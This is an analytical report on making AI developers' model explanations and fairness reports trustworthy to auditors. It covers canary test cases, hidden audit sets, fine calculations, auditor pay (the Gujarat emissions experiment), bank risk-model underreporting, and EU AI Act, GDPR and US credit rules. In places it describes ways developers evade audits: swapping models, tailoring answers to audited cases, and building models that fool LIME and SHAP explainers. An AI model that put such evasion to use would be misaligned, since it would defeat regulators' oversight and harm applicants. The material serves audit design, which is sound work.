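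They also designed a method for dividing the auditor's attention that anticipates the developer's response. In preliminary simulations where some harms mattered more than others, it did 13% to 20% better on their measure than giving more attention to the more important harms. They leave open whether real developers behave this way, though Meta's clean-up of popular searches suggests at least one large company does. They also assume that the developer knows how the auditor has divided its attention, so an auditor could weaken the incentive to tailor answers by keeping the division secret until the developer has finished its work.

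### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it blocks | What it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries | Widespread false answers | Known true answers that the developer can't recognise | A few well-placed lies |
| Private prior knowledge | Answers that don't fit the known facts | Data that the developer hasn't seen | Small lies about borderline cases |
| Hidden audit set | Lies or improvements aimed only at the sampled cases | A large, representative pool, and canaries to catch lies | Lies or better treatment across the whole pool |
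| Proof of the explanation | Switching models and rerunning the explainer | A public commitment and enough computing power | Models built to fool the explainer; use of another model for real decisions |
| Trusted hardware | Running a different program from the one declared | Trust in the chip's manufacturer | The same gaps as a proof |
| Access to weights and records | False answers, and most substitutions of one model for another | Legal powers, skilled staff and secure handling | Altered records; real improvement only where the auditor looks |
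| Scoring equivalent content alike | Switching to a version with a better score | Published groups, correct labels and a classifier that catches each kind of harm | Harms that the classifier misses |
| Dividing attention with the developer's response in mind | Some of the shift of harm to less visible areas | Estimates of the developer's costs and of how much each harm matters | Harms that still get little attention |

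## What penalties and auditor arrangements make honesty pay?

A lender deciding whether to lie to an auditor weighs what it gains if the lie succeeds against what it loses if the auditor finds out. Suppose that a flattering explanation is worth G to the lender and that the auditor detects it with probability p. Detection cancels the gain and brings a fine F. On average the lie pays

(1 − p)·G − p·F,

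while an honest report pays nothing extra. Honesty is therefore at least as profitable when

F ≥ G·(1 − p)/p.

The table applies this to a gain of 10 million euros, using the detection rates for an audit of 400 applicants with 20 canaries. The last column is for a lender that keeps its gain even after the auditor catches it, perhaps because it has already used the model for years, so the fine has to be at least G/p.

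| False answers | Chance of detection | Fine needed if detection cancels the gain | Fine needed if the lender keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% | €95 million | €105 million |
| 6 | 26% | €28 million | €38 million |
| 30 | 79% | €2.7 million | €13 million |
| 40 | 88% | €1.4 million | €11 million |

The first row probably overstates the problem. G is how much more the lender gains by lying than by taking its best honest option, which may be to fix the model. A lender that needs only two false answers has a gap barely above the tolerance. If it could close the gap for half a million euros, lying saves it only that much, and a fine of 4.8 million euros is enough.

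Repeating the audit also reduces the fine needed. If the lender must pass five independent audits to keep its 10 million, the chance that at least one exposes it rises from 9.5% to 39%, and the fine needed falls from 95 million to about 15 million.

### Fines that a developer cannot pay

A start-up with 20 million euros in assets has no more to fear from a fine of 95 million than from one of 20 million. If A is the most that a regulator can collect, the condition becomes

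p ≥ G/(G + A).

With G at 10 million and A at 20 million, the auditor has to catch at least one lie in three. If a lender falsifies two answers out of 400, catching it that often would take 81 canaries instead of 20. A regulator dealing with small developers therefore has to spend more on detection or find something else it could take away, such as the developer's licence or a deposit required before it accepts any report.

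A regulator may also hesitate to collect a fine that would bankrupt a lender with many customers. If lenders expect this, the effective fine is lower than the official one.

### Honest mistakes

An audit can also catch a lender that has not lied. A canary might fail because the lender updated its model after the original decision, or because a clerk entered the wrong income. Suppose that an honest lender has a probability a of paying the fine by mistake. Honesty then costs a·F on average, and the condition for deterrence becomes

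F ≥ G·(1 − p)/(p − a).

At a detection rate of 9.5%, a false-alarm rate of 1% raises the fine needed to deter lying from 95 million to about 106 million. A false-alarm rate of 5% raises it to 201 million, and honest lenders can then expect to lose 10 million each to mistaken fines, as much as a successful lie would have earned them. If honest lenders are flagged as often as lying ones, no fine will deter lying.

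The direction of errors helps separate mistakes from lies. If an honest lender's errors are equally likely to help or hurt it, the chance that at least nine out of ten will favour it is about 1%. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) compares the estimates of nine large US banks that had lent to the same borrowers. The banks' estimates of how likely a borrower was to default differed widely, but only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. Their estimates of how much they would lose after a default were more suspicious. Many banks differed from the median consistently in one direction, which significantly changed how much capital they had to hold. A consistent difference can be honest, but it gives the auditor a reason to look further.

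An auditor can correct scattered errors without a fine and reserve the large penalties for patterns that chance would rarely produce.

### Will the auditor carry out the checks?

If the threat of a check keeps every lender honest, the checks never find anything. An auditor with a limited budget will then be tempted to skip them.

Suppose that a check costs the auditor 50,000 euros and always exposes a lie, and that catching a lie is worth 1 million to the auditor. Checking is then worthwhile only if at least 5% of lenders lie. If fewer do, the auditor stops checking and more lenders start to lie, while if more do, the auditor checks everybody and they stop. In equilibrium, exactly 5% of lenders lie and the auditor checks each lender with probability G/(G + F), where G is the lender's gain from an undetected lie and F is the fine. If both are 10 million, the auditor checks half of all lenders.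 Raising the fine to 90 million reduces this to one in ten, but 5% of lenders still lie because the drop in checks offsets the higher fine. To reduce lying, the auditor has to be bound to a checking rate that it would otherwise abandon.

Economists first studied this problem in lending. In Townsend (1979), *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification*, only the borrower knows its income unless someone pays to check it. If checks cannot be random, the best contract is ordinary debt, in which the borrower owes a fixed sum and the investor checks its income only if it claims that it cannot pay. This avoids the cost of checking borrowers that pay in full, which have nothing to gain from lying about the rest of their income. An auditor of AI models can save money in a similar way by checking only the lenders that send clean reports, because a lender has no reason to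 invent a violation.

Townsend's contract depends on the investor's promise to check. The lecture notes *Financial Contracts and the Theory of Debt* point out that the contract minimises monitoring costs but is not efficient after the fact. Since no borrower lies, a borrower that says it cannot pay is telling the truth, and checking it wastes money. Hvide and Leite, in *Optimal Debt Contracts Under Costly Enforcement*, found that when the contract cannot include that promise, debt is still the best contract, but investors are sometimes lenient and some borrowers default even though they could pay.

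Announcing the number of checks in advance is one way to make the promise binding. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, analyse this for data deletion. When people ask an AI company to delete their data, the company also has to remove the data's influence from its trained models, which makes those models less accurate. It therefore prefers to do the job loosely. Let ε measure how loosely, with 0 meaning complete removal. An auditor running m tests catches the company with probability 1 − exp(−mε). If each test costs c, an auditor that has announced nothing and wants the most fine revenue after costs will choose

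m = (1/ε)·ln(F·ε/c)

tests, or none if F·ε is below c. For a fine 20 times the cost of a test, this gives:

| Looseness of deletion (ε) | Tests | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.10 | 6.9 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 4.6 | 90% |

Lin and colleagues find that when fines and the volume of deletion requests are both high, an auditor may do better to test less as requests increase. More requests make proper deletion more expensive, so the company deletes data less thoroughly and each test becomes more likely to catch it. A few tests are enough to catch a very careless company. Testing is also not worthwhile when a company deletes data thoroughly enough.

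They also prove that the auditor is always better off announcing the number of tests. But their auditor counts fines as income. If it values that income enough, it announces fewer tests than it would have run in secret, and the company deletes less thoroughly. A regulator that wants compliance should therefore not let its auditors keep the fines. In their simulations, calibrated on a small model that recognises handwritten digits, compliance improved sharply as the fine rose to about twice the cost of one test, then levelled off.

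### Which claims deserve a check?

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, consider someone who has a single prize to award and cannot charge for it or impose fines. Each candidate knows how much good the prize would do in its hands, and a check reveals this perfectly but costs money. They prove that the best rule names a favoured candidate and a threshold:

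1. If every other candidate's claim is below the threshold, after subtracting the cost of checking it, the favoured candidate wins without a check.
2. Otherwise, the judge checks the candidate with the highest claim net of checking costs, who wins if the claim is true.

In a simple example, a regulator has one place in a pilot scheme and two lenders apply. The quality of each lender's model is uniform between 0 and 1, and a check costs 0.08 on the same scale. Awarding the place unchecked to a lender favoured in advance yields 0.5 on average. If the other lender truthfully claims quality t, checking the higher claim yields (1 + t²)/2 − 0.08 on average. This exceeds 0.5 when t is above 0.4, so the regulator should check only if the other lender claims more than 0.4. This rule yields 0.61 on average, compared with 0.59 for always checking the higher claim and 0.5 for never checking. Neither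 lender gains by exaggerating, because doing so can change who wins only if the exaggerated claim passes a check.

Ben-Porath and colleagues find that a candidate is more likely to be the favourite if it is expensive to check. That makes sense if candidates can't change the cost of checking, but in AI regulation it could give developers a reason to make their models harder to examine, because they might then win approval without a check.

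Most regulators also approve many developers and can impose some penalty. In *Optimal Allocation With Ex Post Verification And Limited Penalties* (2017), there is still a single prize, but the judge can check the winner afterwards and impose a limited penalty for a false claim. With many candidates, the best rule is to shortlist everyone above a threshold and some of those below it, then pick a winner from the shortlist at random. This gives weak candidates some chance of winning honestly, so they have less reason to lie.

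### Tests that developers can falsify at a cost

*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) uses the same reasoning. A developer can secretly change what goes into a test but loses more the further it moves from the truth. The motivating example is a carmaker that cheats on an emissions test. The regulator's best test sets a stricter standard than the law requires, and under it the regulator sometimes knowingly approves car models that break the law.

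Suppose each lender has a margin, the number of points by which its approval gap is below the legal tolerance, so that a negative margin is a violation. Approval is worth 1 to the lender, and faking each point of margin costs 0.1. If the test passes everyone with an apparent margin of at least 0, a lender at −4 can pass by faking 4 points for 0.4. If the test requires a margin of 10, no violator tries to pass, because faking enough points would cost more than approval is worth. A compliant lender at +4 can fake the other 6 points for 0.6 and still gain 0.4. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this *productive falsification*, because the regulator ends up approving exactly the models it should. However, a compliant lender with a margin of only 0.1 spends almost the whole value of its approval on faking the rest.

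If margins instead run from −4 to +5, no honest model can meet a standard of 10. The strictest usable standard is 5, and a lender at −1 could fake the missing 6 points for 0.6, leaving a profit of 0.4. The regulator can remove the incentive to fake by giving lenders that show a margin of −1 a 0.4 probability of approval, and those that show −3 a probability of 0.2. This approves some violators, but fewer than if they all faked a margin of 5. A public authority would find it hard to defend approving known violators by lottery, however, so the stricter standard is the more practical part of the result.

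How well a test works depends on what it costs a developer to fake a point. When the cost is low, the best test has to reject some compliant models too, and when faking is free, no test is informative unless the regulator can detect the faking. Misleading explanations can take very little effort to produce, as with the models that fooled LIME and SHAP, so a stricter standard for explanations would achieve little by itself. Perez-Richet and Skreta count expected fines as part of the cost, so canaries and penalties can make a strict standard work. They also find that a regulator that can detect falsification does better with more grades than pass and fail, because it can then lower a result in proportion to the falsification it finds.

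### The incentive not to know

A duty to disclose can discourage a lender from calculating its racial gap, and audits can discourage it from understanding its model at all. In Lambin and Raizonville (2022), *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, a firm's algorithm may cause harm without the firm's knowledge. The firm chooses how explainable to make it (x) and how much to spend on self-audits and repairs, which determines the probability e that it complies. The firm's expected cost is

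C(x) + Ψ(x, e) + (1 − e)·m·η(x)·F.

C is the cost of changing the algorithm's natural level of explainability, and Ψ is the cost of complying, which falls as the firm understands its algorithm better. The last term is the expected fine. The regulator audits with probability m, and an audit finds an existing problem with probability η(x), which may also rise with explainability because a clearer algorithm helps the auditor as well as the firm's own staff.

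Suppose a lender's opaque model has a 20% chance of breaking the rules, the regulator audits half of all lenders, and an audit of an opaque model finds 30% of violations. With a fine of 10 million euros, the lender expects to pay 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 10, or 0.30 million. If it makes the model explainable, audits find 60% of violations. If its staff can use the explanations to reduce the chance of a violation to only 12%, the expected fine rises to 0.36 million, and the lender is better off keeping the model opaque even if the explanation tools are free. If they can reduce it to 5%, the expected fine falls to 0.15 million, which gives the lender a reason to invest in the tools.

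Raising the fine doesn't change which option is cheaper in this example. In the first case, a fine ten times higher increases the advantage of ignorance from 0.06 million to 0.6 million. Lambin and Raizonville cite earlier work on law enforcement that similarly concluded that larger penalties encourage firms to spend more on avoiding detection. They also cite a model in which more frequent inspections encourage concealment, while more thorough ones encourage openness.

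Requiring developers to disclose how explainable their models are encourages them to invest in explainability if it has no effect on how well audits work. The regulator expects a firm that understands its algorithm to comply, and so audits it less. But if explainability makes audits much more effective, the regulator may audit firms with explainable models more, since that is where it will find violations. Lambin and Raizonville call this *regulatory opportunism* and show that disclosure can then reduce investment in explainability. They suggest a minimum standard of explainability in such cases, and expect that making firms prove their innocence would strongly increase the incentive to explain.

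A requirement to calculate approval gaps would help here too, because a lender cannot avoid a bad result by failing to understand its model.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

An auditor that depends on the developer for its income has a reason to approve a flattering report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where highly polluting factories must hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Auditors that file false reports can lose their licences, but this threat had not worked. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, less than it usually cost to collect and analyse the samples, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

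The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. For about half of them, Duflo and colleagues changed the arrangement in four ways:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

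In the other factories, the usual arrangement continued. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings there too, which showed how honest the auditors had been. The clearest evidence is the share of readings just below the legal limit for particulates in smoke:

| Readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Usual arrangement | 73% | 19% |
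| New arrangement | 39% | 14% |

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the particulate limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The new arrangement reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms joining the scheme.

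The factories responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or by 0.11 to 0.14 if extreme readings are capped. The dirtiest factories accounted for most of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues connect this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. The regulator did impose such penalties, cutting off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten in the year before the experiment.

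The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the treated factories got them all together. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but there was no separate control group for it. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce each other. Repeat readings do less if a factory can still choose a lenient auditor, and a higher fee does little if nobody checks the auditor's work.

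### Banks that supply their own risk models

For years, banks have given supervisors their own models of their risks. Under international rules known as Basel II, a large bank may use its internal models to estimate how likely its borrowers are to default. The lower the estimates, the less capital it has to hold against losses.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied individual loans in Germany and found that banks systematically underreported risk, especially where they had more to gain. In an earlier draft, the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below actual default rates. Banks charged higher interest rates on the loans covered by the new models, even though they reported lower risk for them, so they seem to have known about risk that they left out of their reports to supervisors. In a policy brief for the Cato Institute, Behn and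 colleagues concluded that simpler and more transparent rules would work better.

*Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compares different banks' risk estimates for the same borrower, using loans the banks had made jointly in the United States. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, and the difference was greater for large, risky and opaque loans. The pattern remained after Plosser and Santos controlled for permanent differences between banks, such as a generally optimistic modelling team. Estimates from banks with less capital also explained less of the variation in loan prices. A 2014 draft of the paper reported gaps of up to 1 percentage point in the estimated probability of default, enough to raise the capital ratio on a typical loan portfolio by as much as 33%.

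Leitner and Yilmaz (2017), in *Regulating a Model*, show how a supervisor's demand for every model a bank has built can backfire. In their example, a bank wants to invest in a project, and four situations are equally likely. The bank's shareholders gain from some bad investments because its creditors bear part of the loss.

| Situation | Project's total value | Value to shareholders |
|---|---|---|
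| 1 | −0.8 | −0.17 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.22 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The bank can build a detailed model that identifies the situation, or a rough one that only distinguishes situation 1 from the rest. If the supervisor sees everything and the bank builds the detailed model, the supervisor will allow the investment only in situation 4. The bank therefore builds only the rough model, gets permission in situations 2, 3 and 4, and invests in all three, which gives an average total value of 0.05. If the supervisor lets the bank keep a second model private, the bank shows the rough one and uses the detailed one to avoid investing in situation 3, which raises the average to 0.10. With less debt, however, the bank would build the detailed model even under full monitoring, and the average would be 0.15.

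Leitner and Yilmaz find that full monitoring is best when a bank gains either a lot or very little from producing information, and that less monitoring may be better when the gain is moderate. Their case for leaving a bank some privacy relies on its shareholders and supervisor disliking some of the same investments. A lender that profits from discrimination would use a private analysis to discriminate more effectively, so the argument doesn't justify letting such a lender withhold its internal fairness tests from the auditor.

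### From emissions and loans to explanations

Random assignment and central payment carry over to AI audits most easily, because an auditor's wish to please a paying client doesn't depend on what the auditor measures. AI regulators would also need enough qualified auditors and would have to act on their findings. More truthful reports would probably not have reduced pollution in Gujarat if the regulator had ignored them.

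Repeat checks are harder to transfer to model explanations because a complicated model generally has no single true explanation for a second auditor to find. Two competent laboratories should measure roughly the same amount of soot from a chimney, and a loan eventually defaults or doesn't, but reproducing a SHAP chart would confirm only that the first auditor calculated it correctly. Repeat checks work better for approval gaps and for claims about a defined group of applicants.

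The comparison between banks is also of limited use here, because banks that lend to the same borrower are estimating the same risk, while two lenders may use different models and honestly give different explanations. The German evidence suggests a better comparison, between what a developer tells its auditor and what it relies on in its own business. If a lender reports that postcode hardly matters, but its pricing team uses postcode to predict the model's scores, the auditor has grounds to investigate. Developers that expect such comparisons may stop writing down their analyses, for the reasons Leitner and Yilmaz give.

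### When rival sources help

An auditor can also hear from someone who wants it to reach the opposite conclusion from the one the developer wants. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied this in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), assuming that the parties can withhold evidence but not falsify it. With a single informed party, the receiver has to be sceptical of silence. With several, even a naive receiver can reach the truth, as long as for every wrong conclusion some informed party prefers the truth and can prove it. In the secret-number experiment, receivers guessed about 2 when the sender stayed silent, though the number was often 1. A second player who knew the number and earned more for low guesses would have revealed the number whenever it was 1.

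Competition can also remove the advantage lenders get from choosing the explanation method. In the earlier example, lenders with 30 compliant models won 60 approvals by using a method that also cleared 30 violators. Suppose a consumer group wants as many refusals as possible and can run any test on the 60 models with clean reports. It gains by running one that separates the compliant models from the violators, because the auditor then refuses the violators. The lenders cannot prevent this by choosing a different method, so the auditor learns exactly which models comply.

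In *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica show that this result depends on each party being able to produce, acting alone, any more informative outcome that the parties could produce together. If this condition holds, competition never leaves the receiver with less information than the parties would reveal if they colluded. If it fails, competition can leave the receiver with less information when the parties have certain preferences. A consumer group that has only a few refusal letters doesn't meet the condition, because it cannot run the test that would expose the 30 bad models.

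Rivals are also of little help to auditors if they share the interests of the company being audited. Lenders that all use one vendor's explanation tool may know its weaknesses, but each of them benefits when auditors trust it. Even a rival that would gain from exposing the weaknesses may accept a private settlement and keep quiet.

Evidence that nobody can verify is also a problem. A lender's SHAP chart and a consumer group's LIME chart may contradict each other even if both are calculated correctly. The dispute becomes useful when each side has to make claims about decisions that the auditor can check. A regulator that wants help from rivals should therefore give them secure access to the model and the decision records, and ask them to find applicants for whom the lender's explanation is wrong.

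## What do current laws require of developers' explanations?

A regulator can give rivals secure access to a lender's model only if the law first gives the regulator access. Laws on explanations can require a developer to disclose them, punish it for false statements, or give someone the power to check what it says. Requiring disclosure achieves little when a bad model can produce the same explanation as a good one. Fines for lying also do little if nobody can discover the lie.

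### What applies in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules, but lenders don't have to follow most of them yet. The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include models that score people's creditworthiness. Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the systems with the 2027 date. The stated reasons for the postponement are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

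Many existing models will remain exempt after the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027. The rules will cover a system already in use on that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate 2030 deadline. A lender therefore has a reason to launch its model before the rules take effect and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

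The authorities' powers to investigate began on 2 August 2026, as the postponement does not cover them. For the next sixteen months, the authorities can inspect high-risk systems whose developers don't yet have to meet the high-risk requirements.

### What a developer has to disclose

Article 11 of the Act will require the developer of a high-risk system to write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and lets authorities assess it. An annex lists the minimum contents, which include the system's general logic, the main design choices, and the measures used to test for accuracy and "potentially discriminatory impacts", with signed test reports. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The test results are likely to help an auditor more than the account of the logic, because an auditor with the data can recompute them. But the annex doesn't specify a measure of discrimination,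 so the developer can choose one.

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the businesses that use it to interpret its output. Bordt and colleagues analysed a draft with similar wording in 2022 and concluded that it arguably created no duty to explain a model, and that it left open what interpretability means technically.

Article 86 of the final Act, reproduced on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, added a right for individuals. It applies when a business uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. A person who believes the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The business that made the decision must provide the explanation, even if it bought the model from a vendor that understands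 it better.

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Article 86 was not postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were postponed. A lender could therefore argue that the right has no effect until December 2027. Article 86 also does not apply when another EU law already provides the same right.

None of this obliges a lender to calculate its approval gap today. The 2026 amendments make the calculation easier by letting more developers and users of AI process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. But the company may not give other parties access to the data, and must delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. An outside auditor who wants to recompute the gap might therefore find the data already deleted.

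### An explanation that contradicted the score

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions. In the leading case, an Austrian operator refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. When CK asked for the reasoning, the agency sent her information, including a score, that showed very good credit standing, and said it had given certain data about her equal weight.

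An Austrian court found this inadequate in 2019, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the decision. A second court appointed an expert, who said CK needed her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores from the six months before and after hers, all calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the explanation. Such a list could expose a false reason by showing that it also applied to people who got a different result.

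The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) that CK, whom a credit agency had scored, could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, the agency might satisfy the requirement by saying how far different data would have changed the result. If the real profile differed from the score CK received, the agency also had to explain the difference.

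"Actually applied" comes close to requiring faithful explanations, and a lender that explained a cleaner substitute model would violate it. It does less to prevent selective disclosure, because a lender with many true counterfactuals could still pick a flattering one. An authority could at least test the chosen counterfactual by running the altered application through the model.

The agency had also argued that trade secrets excused it from saying more, and Austrian law generally denied access in such cases. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this blanket exception. A company that considers information secret must give it to the competent authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The same applies to other people's data, so an authority could examine the expert's list of scores even if CK never received it. But the ruling did not give CK a right to everything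 she would need to verify the explanation.

The European consumer organisation BEUC wants the same standard to apply to Article 86. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the two laws share the word "meaningful" and the purpose of helping people challenge decisions. It asks for official guidelines under which a customer would first request an explanation, then complain to an authority if the explanation suggested a violation. This would bring suspicious cases to someone who can investigate them, but it would do less about a well-made flattering explanation, which would give the customer no reason to complain.

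### What a false answer costs

Article 99, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, sets fines of up to 7.5 million euros or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for giving authorities "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a request. The word "misleading" could cover a lender that computes fifty explanations and submits the best one, even if all its numbers are right. The rule doesn't cover a flattering report the lender volunteers. Once the high-risk duties apply, false technical documentation could also breach the developer's own obligations, which carries a maximum fine of 15 million euros or 3% of turnover.

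The lower fine for lying weakens the incentive to admit a violation. A large company that has broken a high-risk duty could pay 3% of its turnover if it admits this when an authority asks. If it lies, it could pay 4% if the authority finds out and imposes both maximum fines, and nothing otherwise. Lying is therefore cheaper on average if the chance of detection is below 75%. When setting fines, authorities must consider how far a company cooperated and whether it acted intentionally. If that halved the fine for a company that admitted its violation, the threshold would fall to 37.5%.

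For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two limits applies instead of the higher. A start-up with a turnover of 10 million euros can therefore be fined at most 100,000 euros for a misleading reply, which may be far less than it gains from approval.

The EU AI Act sets maximum fines for violating certain provisions, but Article 86 is not one of them, so the penalty for a poor explanation to a customer will usually depend on national law. The GDPR is stricter, with fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of turnover for violating people's rights of access.

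### Who has the power to check

For most lenders, the authority under the AI Act is their financial supervisor. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74*, authorities get full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to its training and test data when their tasks require it. They can obtain the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and tests based on the developer's own data and documentation have failed to settle the question. An auditor who distrusts those materials may therefore have to test with them before seeing the code. The article doesn't mention the trained model's weights, which an auditor would need to run the model independently.

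General EU product law also lets authorities inspect without notice and obtain product samples under a false identity, and Article 74 lets them do both remotely. If the sampling power covers loan applications, a supervisor could send test cases that the lender cannot recognise, which is what makes canaries effective.

No outsider has to examine a credit model before a lender starts using it. Of the high-risk uses the Act lists, only certain biometric ones currently require an outside assessment, and developers assess their own systems for the rest. Equality bodies can later obtain a system's documentation through the supervisor, so the lender's explanation may still reach someone looking for discrimination.

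The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Financial supervisors still oversee banks' credit models. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the AI Office can order access to the systems it supervises and explanations of them, inspect premises, question staff and appoint outside auditors. A company that gives incomplete answers during an inspection the AI Office has formally ordered can face a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

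The AI Office can request information informally or by a binding decision. A company may ignore an informal request, but the AI Office can draw its own conclusions from the silence. If the company does reply, the information must be correct and not misleading. With a binding decision, the AI Office must also warn the company about fines for incomplete information.

Fines go to the EU's general budget, so the AI Office has no financial reason to tolerate violations. Outside assessments of high-risk systems before launch are less independent. The Commission chooses the assessor, but the developer pays the assessor directly, unlike in the Gujarat experiment.

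The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act let it demand documentation, evaluate a model through an interface or its source code, appoint independent experts and restrict the model's sale. The maximum fine for a misleading answer is 15 million euros or 3% of turnover, the same as for breaking the main rules. This fine has applied since 2 August 2026, because the original Article 113 left it out of the rules that started in August 2025.

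### Credit refusals and bank models in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons. The official commentary requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not omit a principal reason because it seems odd, but doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

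The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to find the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. Both look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average. One uses the average of applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other uses the average of all applicants. The two can give different answers:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
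|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 40 | 45 |
| Credit history | 10 | 25 | 40 |

Income is the main reason under the first method, with a shortfall of 20 points against 15 for credit history. Credit history is the main reason under the second, with a shortfall of 30 points against 25 for income. The commentary also allows any other method that produces substantially similar results, so the lender has some choice. These methods suit a points table, in which each factor has its own score. A complex model has no such scores until someone chooses a way to divide its prediction among the factors.

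An applicant can sue for a violation and recover any actual losses plus up to $10,000 in punitive damages. Federal examiners can inspect a bank's records, and knowingly giving them a materially false answer is a crime.

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance asking banks to have people independent of a model's developers critically examine the model. The guidance did not prescribe an explanation method. Agencies can revise or withdraw such guidance without legislation, so it gives auditors a less secure basis than a statute does.

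### State laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of the models trained with the most computing power. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer above the $500 million threshold. The law does not require an independent audit.

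New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced penalties, including for false statements, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will assess developers.

That month President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot itself repeal a state law, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) still treat both laws as sources of reporting duties. They also point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models specifies what a developer should disclose about the models it uses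 internally. A company can therefore choose much of what its reports contain.

### Should the law name a method?

None of these laws requires LIME, SHAP or a minimum level of fidelity. Regulation B's two sample methods and the "actually applied" standard in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling come closest.

Lawmakers have good reasons to leave the method open. No single method addresses every regulator's concern. A method written into a statute would be slow to change, and developers could build models to fool it. A strict requirement to trace how a model uses its data could rule out black-box models in high-risk uses, including medical ones. Bordt and colleagues warn that this might hold back innovation unnecessarily if regulators could achieve the law's aims in other ways.

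But when the law leaves the method open, the developer usually chooses it, and in the earlier example that choice made a difference of 30 wrongful approvals. It would be better for the statute to stay general and the regulator to choose the method for each audit. The AI Office can already do this, because its requests must specify the information it wants. It could ask for approval rates by group, or for a targeted explainer. A financial supervisor with access to a lender's data could do much the same.

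| Rule | Duty | Penalty for falsehood | Power to verify | Who chooses the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (most duties from December 2027) | Technical documentation; instructions for business users | Up to €7.5m or 1% of turnover for misleading replies to authorities | Access to documents and data; source code as a last resort | Developer, unless the authority makes a specific request |
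| AI Act, Article 86 (start date disputable) | Explanation to the affected person | Usually set by national law | Authority, after a complaint | Business that made the decision |
| AI Act, systems under the AI Office | Answers and explanations on request | Up to €7.5m or 1%; daily penalties for incomplete answers in ordered inspections | Access orders, inspections, outside auditors | AI Office can specify what it wants |
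| AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation on request | Up to €15m or 3% | Commission can evaluate the model | Developer for its documentation; Commission for its evaluations |
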